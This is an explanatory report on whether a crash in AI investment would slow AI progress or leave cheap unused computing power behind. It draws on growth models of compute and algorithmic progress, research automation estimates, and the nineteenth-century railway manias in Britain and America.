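# Would a Crash in AI Investment Slow AI Progress or Leave Cheap Computing Power Behind?

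## What a crash would change and what a compute overhang is

Building large AI models takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Specialized chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), do that arithmetic in data centers, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. Technology companies have steeply increased their spending on these chips and data centers since about 2020. This computing power is usually called compute, and engineers measure it in chips, hours of chip use or single arithmetic operations (FLOP). If the spending stopped, some people who follow the industry expect that AI progress would slow because new chips would no longer arrive, while others expect that it would continue because the existing chips would become cheap to use.

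### From money to capability

AI investment pays for chips and for the buildings and power supply they need. This is capital expenditure, which means spending on assets that last for years. The chips have three uses. Researchers use them to test ideas, usually on models much smaller than the ones released to the public, and chips used this way are called experiment compute. Thousands of chips can also be used together to train a new model, and a training run at or near the largest scale yet attempted is called a frontier training run. The third use is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests and carry out tasks. Experiments and training produce better models, and inference earns revenue from the people who use them. Because of that revenue and the hope of much more, investors pay for a larger round of chips.

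*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, lists researcher time alongside compute as an input to AI progress. Salaries come out of the same budgets as chips, so a crash could shrink both. The effect would be uneven, because a company can dismiss a researcher within weeks but would still have the chips it had already paid for.

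### Three events that people call a crash

Share prices can fall without companies cutting their building plans. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, had dropped more than 5.8% in the month, losing about $2 trillion in market value. Yet Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had doubled their capital spending to $556.9 billion over the first nine months of the year, and three of them had raised their forecasts.

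Lenders can stop lending to weak borrowers while still lending to strong ones. The weak borrowers here are mostly neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money. The strong ones are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies with other profitable business. The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week* reports that in November 2026 a bond of the neocloud CoreWeave traded at a yield of 18%, while lenders were discussing 7 to 7.5% on a new loan to the same company, secured by chips for Meta.

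Finally, total capital expenditure can fall. Only this last event should be called an investment crash, meaning a large and lasting fall in spending on new AI computing capacity. A slightly lower forecast does not qualify. Microsoft lowered its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion in October, but *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running count of what the four largest spenders invest, attributes that to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. In a Bank of America survey reported in *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026), 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months, but a cut by one company would not be a crash if the others kept building.

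A crash in AI share prices can cause investment to fall, but Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AI, has argued that shares could crash without investment falling much, since hyperscalers earn revenue that barely moves with the business cycle. He has also conceded that this seems less plausible now than when he first wrote it, because debt pays for more of the building and capital expenditure has grown relative to revenue. Recent accounts support this. In their most recent quarter, the same five companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, so the other four have to care what lenders and shareholders think.

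As of December 2026, credit for AI data centers has tightened. The extra yield that investors demand on data-center project bonds rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points in three months, according to the Reuters analysis in CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. Large-scale building continues, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta still plan to spend $720–740 billion this year, by Fitzgerald's count.

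### The chips already installed and the chips still to come

Capital expenditure is a flow, measured in dollars per quarter, while the chips already installed are a stock. Fitzgerald's figures give a rough sense of both. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and over $2 trillion in their whole existence. The larger sum is a poor measure of the AI equipment they own, because it also covers warehouses, offices and servers long since scrapped. Still, that equipment must be young, since the companies spent about a quarter of the total, more than $515 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

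If companies stop buying chips, they still have the ones they already bought. But for their computing power to keep growing at the same rate, they have to buy more chips each year than the year before. A company that starts with 100 chips and buys another 100 every year owns 200 after one year, 300 after two and 400 after three, so its yearly growth drops from 100% to 50% to 33% even though it never cuts its spending. To keep doubling, it would have to buy 100 chips, then 200, then 400. Exponential growth in compute therefore ends once spending levels off, and a crash cuts growth to nearly zero. Newer chips do more work per dollar, which reduces the slowdown, but old chips break down, which makes it worse.

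Compute would also keep growing for a while after a crash. Todd points out that past investment has already "baked in" a good deal of future compute, so a cut in capital expenditure might take a couple of years to slow growth. By then, he adds, further advances might have attracted new investment.

An owner who cannot pay can save the running cost of the machines by switching them off. That cost includes power, cooling, space, repairs and staff. The purchase price of the chips is a sunk cost, meaning it has already been spent and switching off will not recover it.

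Suppose, with invented prices, that a company borrows to buy a chip and owes its lender $1.20 for every hour of the chip's life. Running the chip costs another $0.50 an hour. Customers pay $2.50 per GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one AI chip and the unit in which companies rent out compute. The company makes a profit of $0.80 an hour. Then demand collapses, the rent falls to $1.00, and the company loses $0.70 an hour until it goes bankrupt. But the chip still brings in $0.50 an hour more than it costs to run, so a lender who seizes it has no reason to turn it off. An investor who buys it for $5,000 recovers the money after 10,000 hours, a little under 14 months. Turning the chip off saves money only if the rent drops below $0.50.

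But nobody would buy another machine unless chip makers cut their prices. Buying and running a new machine costs $1.70 an hour, and the rent is only $1.00. At any rent between $0.50 and $1.70, owners keep running their old machines but don't buy new ones. Low rent therefore makes compute cheap and also stops its growth, so pointing to cheap compute doesn't rebut the claim that growth would stop.

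### What "compute overhang" has meant

The term comes from an older debate, unrelated to investment crashes, about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2100 and whether vastly superhuman AI would then follow (see, for example, Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion*, 2012). The amount of hardware already available matters in that debate. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has developed the software. As soon as one such system exists, many probably do. If the software instead arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI stays expensive and rare. *Computing overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate took place, focuses on algorithms and describes an overhang as arising when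 new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

People worried that such an overhang could let AI's effects grow too fast for society to adapt. Some argued that if AI always used a sizable share of the world's computing power, its effects could grow only gradually. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* rejects this argument on the ground that intelligence probably has thresholds.

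Usage of the term has since drifted. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post, finds no agreed definition and suggests that an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. The discussion under the post includes a more useful warning that claiming "enough" hardware exists is meaningless without specifying the available methods, because with arbitrarily good methods a developer could train human-level AI on very little hardware.

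Here, a compute overhang means existing computing capacity that could support more AI progress than its present use produces, allowing progress to continue or jump without new building. Idle machines are the clearest example. A cluster that serves a money-losing chatbot also counts if researchers could take it over. Low rental prices alone do not create an overhang. If customers use the cheaper hours to ask more questions, every chip stays busy and research gains nothing. Chips scattered over a hundred small sites are also hard to combine for a frontier training run, which needs many thousands of closely connected chips.

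A fixed stock of machines can also yield more as people learn to use it better. Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same compute produces a more capable model. If a new training method halves the compute needed for a given result, a cluster of 10,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000.

How fast AI capability grows depends on how it is measured. METR uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* starts from that figure and, in what it calls a naive extrapolation, applies a past doubling time of 218 days. AI would then reach tasks that take a person a month of work after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release. If each doubling took twice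 as long, it would take 9.6 years. A crash that only lengthened the doubling time would therefore push such forecasts back by years, even if every existing machine kept running.

### The two positions

The case for a slowdown is that AI has improved while spending on it grew exponentially. More money and people brought more compute and better methods, so if funding and staff stopped growing, compute and methods should improve more slowly. Few products depend so closely on investment. A reader who put this case to Todd contrasted AI with the iPhone, arguing that a burst bubble would probably have hurt the iPhone's technology less because Apple held over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

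Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips, so a chip shortage could also slow the search for methods that would make up for it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence and combine it with the steady growth of both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025. They derive that growth in time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, in which growth slows but doesn't crash, they find that AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. They acknowledge that their experimental evidence is limited, and their model assumes that AI research cannot speed itself up through software alone.

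Those who expect progress to continue argue that after a crash, bankrupt owners' machines would be sold at a low price to whoever still wants them. The price of renting compute would fall towards the cost of running the machines. AI companies that rent their compute would see one of their largest bills shrink, and universities and small firms could afford experiments that were once open to only a few laboratories. The research itself might also change. Investors who want a product soon push researchers to refine what already sells. Without that pressure, researchers with cheap chips that will last a few more years could work on new designs, including one that needs far less compute, which could be worth more than another data center.

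Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes this argument furthest, claiming that software progress alone could plausibly bring faster and faster advances even if hardware stayed constant. Whitfill and colleagues assume this will not happen. Forethought's claim applies only once AI systems can fully automate AI research and development. If a crash came before then, human researchers would have to find better methods on a fixed stock of machines, with whatever help AI could give them at that point.

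Both positions can be largely true, because the amount of compute can stay high after its growth stops. If the price of renting a GPU falls from $2.50 to $1.00 an hour, a university group with $1 million can rent a million GPU-hours instead of 400,000, enough for two and a half times as many experiments. But a laboratory that wants to train a model at ten times the largest scale yet attempted may need a cluster that nobody has built, and cheaper rental won't provide one. Progress at the frontier can therefore slow while more researchers gain access to serious computing power.

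People still disagree about how well more research on existing machines could make up for machines that were never built. The answer depends on whether ideas that work in small experiments still work at full scale, and on how quickly methods improve when experiment compute stops growing. METR's paper predicts that limits to compute scaling will slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. A crash would put that extra investment in doubt, because the money for algorithms comes largely from the same investors as the money for chips.

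## What growth models predict when computing power stops growing

Two models from 2025 and 2026 estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly, stopped growing or shrank. Both describe the search for better algorithms with an equation economists use for invention in general. Their estimates differ for the case where compute stops growing, mainly because only one model includes AI systems helping with the research.

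### When progress keeps pace with compute

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, C is the compute spent on training and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, each operation does the work of two. The time horizon Y depends only on the product, so Y = F(AC). Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is experiment compute. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have made the easy ones. If E grows steadily and A lags behind, the fraction rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. If A runs ahead, progress slows down. A therefore settles at a growth rate λ/β times that of E.

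Both factors in AC then grow in proportion to compute. For this model to fit the steady growth of both from 2019 to 2025, F must be a power law, meaning that the horizon is proportional to effective compute (AC) raised to a fixed power. As long as experiments and training keep their shares of R&D compute, the horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of R&D compute, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

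Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms and differ mostly in compute, so if the power law holds, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope. They had 30 data points, with most horizons inferred from benchmark scores. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups (R² 0.906). The Llama models all trained on the same body of text whatever their size, and correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gave a horizon 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell a little below the line.

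That supports the link from compute to horizon, but not the link from experiments to better algorithms, because the algorithms within each family never changed.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's compute projection, which assumes steady growth after 2030, to forecast that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress remains to be made when compute growth slows. When they also included the leveling off among the largest models, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

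Measured horizons have since risen faster than the seven-month doubling from which the forecast starts. *Recursive R&D Atlas*, a website that compiles such figures, lists horizons of four minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for March 2026, a doubling every 3.2 months. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, so later ones are hard to interpret. A working month is about 167 hours, less than four doublings from 12 hours, so AI would reach one-month tasks in 2030 even if every doubling after March 2026 took 14 months. The forecast's dates therefore look too late, and the multiple that links horizon growth to compute growth may not be fixed.

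### A cut in the flow of compute

The other model is a 2026 adaptation of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how soon AI will take over coding and then the rest of AI research. It compares two imaginary companies that stop adding compute on the same day. One keeps all its R&D compute, while the other loses nine tenths of it, with the loss spread evenly across experiments, AI research agents and training.

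Many growth models multiply all the compute ever used for training by the current quality of algorithms. This works while everything grows smoothly but fails when compute drops suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has used 100 units of compute to train its best model and adds 10 a month until a crash leaves it with 1 a month. Cutting the total in proportion, from 100 to 10, would erase nine tenths of the model's training, although the company still has the model and can keep improving it. Leaving the total at 100 is also wrong, because when algorithms become twice as good, the product doubles to 200, as though the company had redone all its old training using the new methods but no extra compute. Better algorithms double only the value of each new month of training, from 1 unit to 2.

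The adapted model therefore adds up effective compute as the company uses it. If Q is the running total and T is the training compute used per year, then dQ/dt = AT, and the rate of progress is the growth rate of Q, or AT/Q. Algorithms follow the same law as before, except that ε replaces λ as the elasticity of research effort to compute, so a 1% cut in compute reduces research effort by ε%.

If T falls by a factor of k, AT/Q falls by the same factor, so a tenfold cut immediately makes progress ten times slower. Progress then partly recovers, because Q now grows slowly while A keeps rising as algorithms improve. AT/Q therefore rises until Q grows as fast as A.

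To find the lasting slowdown, N, compare the two companies when each reaches the same Q. The growth rate of Q equals AT/Q, so A equals Q times that growth rate, divided by T. The company with less compute has a growth rate N times lower and a T that is k times lower. Its algorithms must therefore be k/N times better, since it has to make up in software what it lacks in hardware. They also improve more slowly, because research effort is k^ε times lower and because further improvements are (k/N)^β times harder to find. Hence

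N = k^ε × (k/N)^β, which gives N = k^((ε+β)/(1+β)).

If ideas barely get harder to find (β near zero), the slowdown equals only the loss of research effort, k^ε. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor k.

In simulations over a range of plausible parameters, a tenfold cut in compute makes progress about 6 times slower (N ≈ 6), with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Based on a poll of AI researchers, the AI Futures Model assumes that ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, so ε is about 0.4. A β of 1.7 then reproduces the central estimate, because the exponent is 2.1/2.7, or about 0.78, and 10^0.78 is about 6. With the same exponent, halving compute makes progress about 1.7 times slower, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 1.9.

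These factors are relative to a company whose compute has already stopped growing, so the loss relative to today's pace would be larger. They also depend on the assumption that a company can keep improving one model forever. If some advance required training a new model from scratch, the company with a tenth of the compute would fall further behind.

### Three kinds of crash

If compute grows only half as fast, the horizon doubling time in the proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues rises from seven months to 14. An appendix adds human researchers as a second input, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. Horizon growth then falls by about 45%, which makes the doubling time about 13 months. The flow model gives the same proportional slowdown if AI systems contribute nothing to research, and a smaller one if they do. Compute growth will probably slow even without a crash.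 The AI Futures Model already includes an assumed slowdown in the growth of experiment compute, from about threefold a year to about twofold by 2030, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expects longer lead times to slow compute growth.

If compute stays at its present level, the proportional rule gives zero growth, but only in the long run. Training compute stops contributing to growth at once. Because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, against about 3.5-fold for algorithms by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, horizon growth immediately drops to a little under half its old rate. Algorithmic progress then slows too, because E is fixed while A keeps rising. Progress never quite stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The equation implies that the growth rate of algorithms halves after about six months if β is 1.7, or after about two years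 if β is 0.4, and falls to a third after twice that time.

The AI Futures Model predicts more progress from software. With one forecaster's settings, AI fully automates coding in 2030 if compute keeps growing. If growth stops at the start of 2027, that happens in 2039, so the wait is about four times as long. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it happens in March 2031, a delay of about a year. The delay is shorter because by 2029 there would be many more chips, and AI would be closer to doing the research itself. A freeze also slows the step from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. That step takes well over five years with a freeze in 2027 and four with a freeze in 2029, compared with 16 months if compute keeps growing.

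The worst of the three crashes halves the compute in research use and leaves it there. Based on the proportional model's slope, a new model trained on half the compute would have a horizon about 27% shorter than the old one's. A company would keep using its old model until better algorithms made up the difference, which would take more than six months even at the old pace of algorithmic progress. After that, progress would fade as it does in a freeze. In the flow model, the halving causes a lasting slowdown of 1.7 times, on top of the slowdown from the freeze itself. Multiplying this by the fourfold delay from a 2027 freeze gives a slowdown of nearly seven times, but this is only a rough guide because the two factors come from different versions of the model.

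### Whether researchers can replace chips

Both models treat experiments as the main limit on research. The proportional model leaves researchers out of its main equation, and in the AI Futures Model, progress depends almost entirely on experiment compute once AI does much of the work. Even in the appendix that includes human researchers, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by 45%, so by the same formula, stopping compute growth entirely would cut it by 90%. A company that kept hiring at the old rate but had a fixed stock of chips would progress at about a tenth of its former pace.

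We can't tell from the record since 2019 whether this is right, because staff and compute both grew quickly throughout and either could have improved the algorithms. Spending is another source of evidence, since a company that spends well puts more money into the inputs that help more. Under standard assumptions, an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures showing that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Yet the appendix with human researchers uses an estimate of two thirds for labor's weight at OpenAI.

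Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used company data to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well labor can replace compute. If σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input holds research back, and at 0 an extra researcher without extra compute adds nothing. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used much more compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But models also grew, and a useful experiment may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near frontier scale instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

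The data are too weak to choose between these estimates. Headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages are guesses, and Whitfill and Wu assume that every company used a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. The −0.10 estimate is especially fragile because that assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance.

For a moderate crash, though, the choice of σ matters less than it seems. If labor and compute have equal weight and compute is halved, research effort falls by 27% with σ at 2.58 and by 50% with σ at 0. The choice matters more when a company tries to recover by adding labor. It needs 1.6 times as much labor to restore its old research effort if σ is 2.58, while no amount of labor is enough if σ is 0.

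In between, fixed compute limits how fast software can progress, but that limit can be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a σ of 0.83, in which unlimited, extremely capable AI labor on today's compute would make software progress about 30 times faster. So a company could be short of compute, in the economists' sense, and still speed up a lot. If its compute were halved, it would need 2.2 times as much labor to return to its previous rate of progress.

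*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to argue that labor matters a good deal. In it, a company has the same total compute as a leading laboratory but a fifth of the staff, each working 50 times more slowly. Anyone who expects this company to find far fewer new algorithms should also expect a large number of fast AI researchers to find many more. The argument counts against the claim that only chips matter, but it doesn't show that adding researchers would help as much as losing them would hurt, because a laboratory may badly need its present staff and still gain little from a thousand more.

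AI systems that do research run on chips too, so a crash that halves a company's R&D compute also halves its AI workforce, unless the company takes chips from its experiments. Renting cheap chips could restore that workforce, but a larger one helps only with work that AI can already do. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater efficiency yields more AI research per chip, but only greater capability reduces the share of tasks that require humans. Early evidence also suggests that the returns to spending on AI researchers diminish quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while money spent on human labor kept producing gains. The agents' results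 come from a single run.

### Algorithms that need scale

Everything so far assumes that better algorithms are equally useful at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this is roughly true of most of the innovations they tested but not of two important changes. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models with one innovation removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed. All the innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10 combined, and they estimate that others known from the literature add less than another factor of 10.

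Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the two changes that matter more as models grow. The larger is the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. The other change is a later correction to how developers balance model size against training data. Extending the transformer trend to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they can explain (on a logarithmic scale) to these two changes. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a commercial model's. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also classes the transformer as an advance whose benefits appear only with enough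 compute.

A freeze wouldn't undo these gains, because the transformer would work as well on an existing cluster after a crash as before it. But it would end the further gains that such algorithms bring as training runs grow. A university that rents cheap chips for small models would also gain less from recent algorithms than their results in frontier models suggest.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability only until A also reaches 100. After that, software research would add nothing until someone builds a larger cluster.

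They also give a reason to doubt it. Developers may have found algorithms that favor large scale because they expected ever more chips and had little reason to look for methods that work well on few. If compute were scarce for years, researchers would look for different methods. This would help progress continue after a crash, but not immediately, since they would have little earlier work to build on. Progress would also depend on whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones, which Epoch AI identifies as a key point of disagreement. Researchers can find improvements that carry over using modest hardware, but if the benefits appear only in huge experiments, a fixed stock of compute limits how many ideas they can test.

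### Could software speed itself up on fixed hardware?

The strongest challenge to the proportional model is that better AI may improve algorithms, which in turn produce better AI, without any new chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop must be to sustain itself, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With fixed inputs, progress would accelerate if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%.

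Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point of improvement in AI models actually raises productivity by 9%. Anthropic's Claude models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt, and the company's staff reported in a survey that the models made them four times as productive. A 9% gain for each of those 16 points compounds to about a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high, but they also expect each point to have a larger effect as models improve.

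An effect of 9% would still soften a freeze considerably. The loop needs 15% to sustain itself, and at that level algorithms would keep improving at a constant rate with no new chips. At 9%, AI would cancel six tenths of the drag from ideas getting harder to find. In the proportional model, algorithmic growth would then take two and a half times as long to halve, or roughly 15 months instead of six, and five years instead of two. But part of the measured gain may come from using more chips. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months. After a freeze, a company could expand that share only by taking compute from experiments and training.

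If AI could do all the research, Forethought expects an initial jump in speed, followed by further acceleration only if the returns to software research, r, exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues' figures put the return at about 1, and the estimate for OpenAI in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix is 0.95. Both figures assume that experiments grow along with labor. If experiments stay fixed and labor has two thirds of the weight, the 0.95 estimate falls to 0.64, so progress would slow after the jump. However, this counts only additional AI researchers, and smarter ones could raise the return.

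Other models are more favorable to acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other fields. Part of this acceleration comes from a loop in which higher output pays for more research. An investment crash would weaken that loop, at least for a time, so the six-year figure can't be applied to a world where computing power has stopped growing.

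In a research note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham list shortages of data, compute and experiments among the things that could cause an acceleration to fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. If a crash came soon, while people still did much of the research, the slowdown in the two models would be the better guide. The later the crash came, the more the outcome would depend on how much research AI could do with the remaining chips.

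## Railway overbuilding in the nineteenth century

People who argue that a crash leaves something useful behind often cite railways. Harford (2025) gives the popular version in *Are bubbles good, actually?*. British investors paid far too much for railway shares in the 1840s and many lost their money, but the railways were built. American railroads went through similar booms before the panics of 1873 and 1893. In both countries the trains kept running after the booms ended, but companies laid much less new track for years.

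### The British Railway Mania

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, which already connected most of its large cities. Good harvests, low interest rates and rising dividends then set off the Railway Mania, a rush to build more. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so historians know how much track the companies planned. Parliament authorized 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Smaller approvals in 1847 and 1848 brought the total to nearly 9,800 miles. By 1852 the network had grown by about 5,300 miles, a little over half of what Parliament had authorized.

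An index of British railway shares fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Construction spending kept rising for two years after the fall began and peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, or 7.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced in a year. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites a slightly lower estimate of 6.7%. Both shares are larger than that of the AI build-out, which a chart in *AI*, a newsletter by Parekh (2026), puts at 3.6% of American GDP. The same chart puts American railroads at 2.2% in their peak year.

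Construction outlasted the boom in shares partly because investors paid for their shares in installments, and a company could demand the next payment even after the share price had collapsed. Odlyzko explains that shareholders also preferred to finish a line for a small return, because a half-finished line earned nothing. Companies today can't usually demand more money from existing shareholders, so a fall in AI share prices might slow construction sooner.

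Odlyzko's yearly figures show how differently construction and use behaved after the peak:

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1855 | 11.3 | 1.6% | 8,280 | 20.5 | 2,476 |
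| 1860 | 10.9 | 1.4% | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

Railway revenue rose in almost every year, even as new projects became scarce. Parliament authorized only eight miles of line in 1850. The network grew by 1,400 miles in 1848 but by only 589 in 1850, and by no more than 460 in any year from 1851 to 1860. Odlyzko's earlier figures show capital investment of about £10 million a year through the 1850s, roughly a quarter of the peak, so *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) overstates the decline when it says investment essentially ceased by the early 1850s. Spending returned to the scale of the 1840s only with another mania in the 1860s.

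The new lines were poor investments but still worth running. Promoters had promised that they would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Odlyzko finds that they usually cost 50 to 100% more than that and brought in only £1,000 to £1,500. Operating costs took about half of the revenue, leaving £500 to £750 a mile on an outlay of £30,000 to £40,000, a return of 1.25 to 2.5% a year. That was too low to justify building a line, but closing one would have meant losing the £500 to £750 a mile it earned each year.

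The East Anglian Railway was one of the worst cases. Its promoters planned 87 miles of track, but by the end of 1848 the company had 68 miles in service and had stopped building. Each mile had cost slightly more than twice the estimate. In 1855 the trains were still running, but the company still paid its ordinary shareholders no dividend.

Very few British railways went bankrupt, because Parliament limited how much they could borrow. The losses fell mainly on holders of ordinary shares, while lenders did well in almost all cases.

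### American railroads in receivership

American railroads borrowed more heavily, so more of them failed. By 1870 the United States had around 50,000 miles of track and was adding about 6,000 a year, according to *U.S. Railroad Construction, 1860-1880*, a teaching page from Virginia Tech. Expanding the network took about a tenth of the country's non-farm labor. In 1873 the bank financing the Northern Pacific Railroad collapsed, and a depression followed, lasting until 1879.

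*Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, a trade-press article from the telecom bust, reports that 89 railroads went bankrupt in the depression that began in 1873 and that construction fell by 80%. Cain's *Road mileage operated by railroads*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics, roughly supports the construction figure. The network grew by about 8,900 miles in 1873 and by an average of 2,000 miles a year over the next four years, a fall of 78%. The table covers only railroads that reported their earnings, so some of the changes reflect which companies reported. The fall is about two thirds if measured from 1870, when the network grew by 6,000 miles.

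Growth did not return to its 1873 pace until 1881, when the network in Cain's table gained 10,800 miles. Decade totals hide this slowdown. Burns's *Railroads In The 1870s* gives 52,922 miles for 1870 and about 93,200 for 1880, which looks like uninterrupted building.

The panic of 1893 put still more of the network into bankruptcy. In December of that year Bradstreet's, a business weekly, counted 24% of the country's railroad mileage in receivership, along with about a fifth of all railroad shares and bonds. In receivership, a court appoints someone to run a company that cannot pay its debts. This could last for years. One 368-mile Minnesota railroad on Bradstreet's list had been in receivership since 1888.

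Suppose, with invented figures, that a railroad takes in $1.5 million a year and spends $1.1 million on fuel, wages and repairs. It has $400,000 left but owes its bondholders $600,000 in interest. If each creditor could seize a stretch of track or a few locomotives, the railroad would soon earn nothing. The court therefore stops creditors from taking the property, and the receiver keeps the trains running while the bondholders negotiate. They might exchange their old bonds for new ones that pay $300,000 a year, plus shares in a reorganized company. The old shareholders lose most or all of their stake, or pay in new money to keep part of it. The railroad can now pay its debts with the same trains, customers and prices as before.

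Writing down a railroad's debt doesn't by itself make transport cheaper, because the freight rate that brings in the most money above running costs is the same whether the owner owes $600,000 or $300,000. Rates fall when several lines compete for too little traffic. Bankruptcy can prolong that competition, because a railroad that has stopped paying interest can survive at rates that would ruin a solvent rival.

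### Did cheap track cause the later growth?

Competition made British travel cheaper. Campbell and Turner reconstructed the network from timetables and removed one stretch of line at a time to see whether passengers could still complete their journeys by rail. The share of stretches with no substitute fell from 67% in 1843 to 29% in 1850. Much of the new track duplicated existing routes, often because a company feared that a rival would build there if it didn't.

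Between 1843 and 1850 the number of passengers rose by 180% but fare revenue rose by only 109%, so the average passenger paid about 25% less. Economic historians who estimate how much railways saved the economy usually assume that demand for travel is inversely proportional to its price. On that assumption, the 25% cut would have raised the number of passengers by about a third, which accounts for about 28% of the actual growth on a logarithmic scale. New lines, a larger economy and everything else that encouraged travel explain the rest.

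This split is rough. Fares fell by less than 25% and explain less of the growth if passengers also took shorter trips or moved to cheaper carriages, but they explain more if passengers responded more strongly to price. The ten largest railways lowered their average fares between 1842 and 1846, yet their receipts grew by 42% with only 25% more track. This is some evidence for a stronger response, although the economy was also booming, which would have increased traffic anyway.

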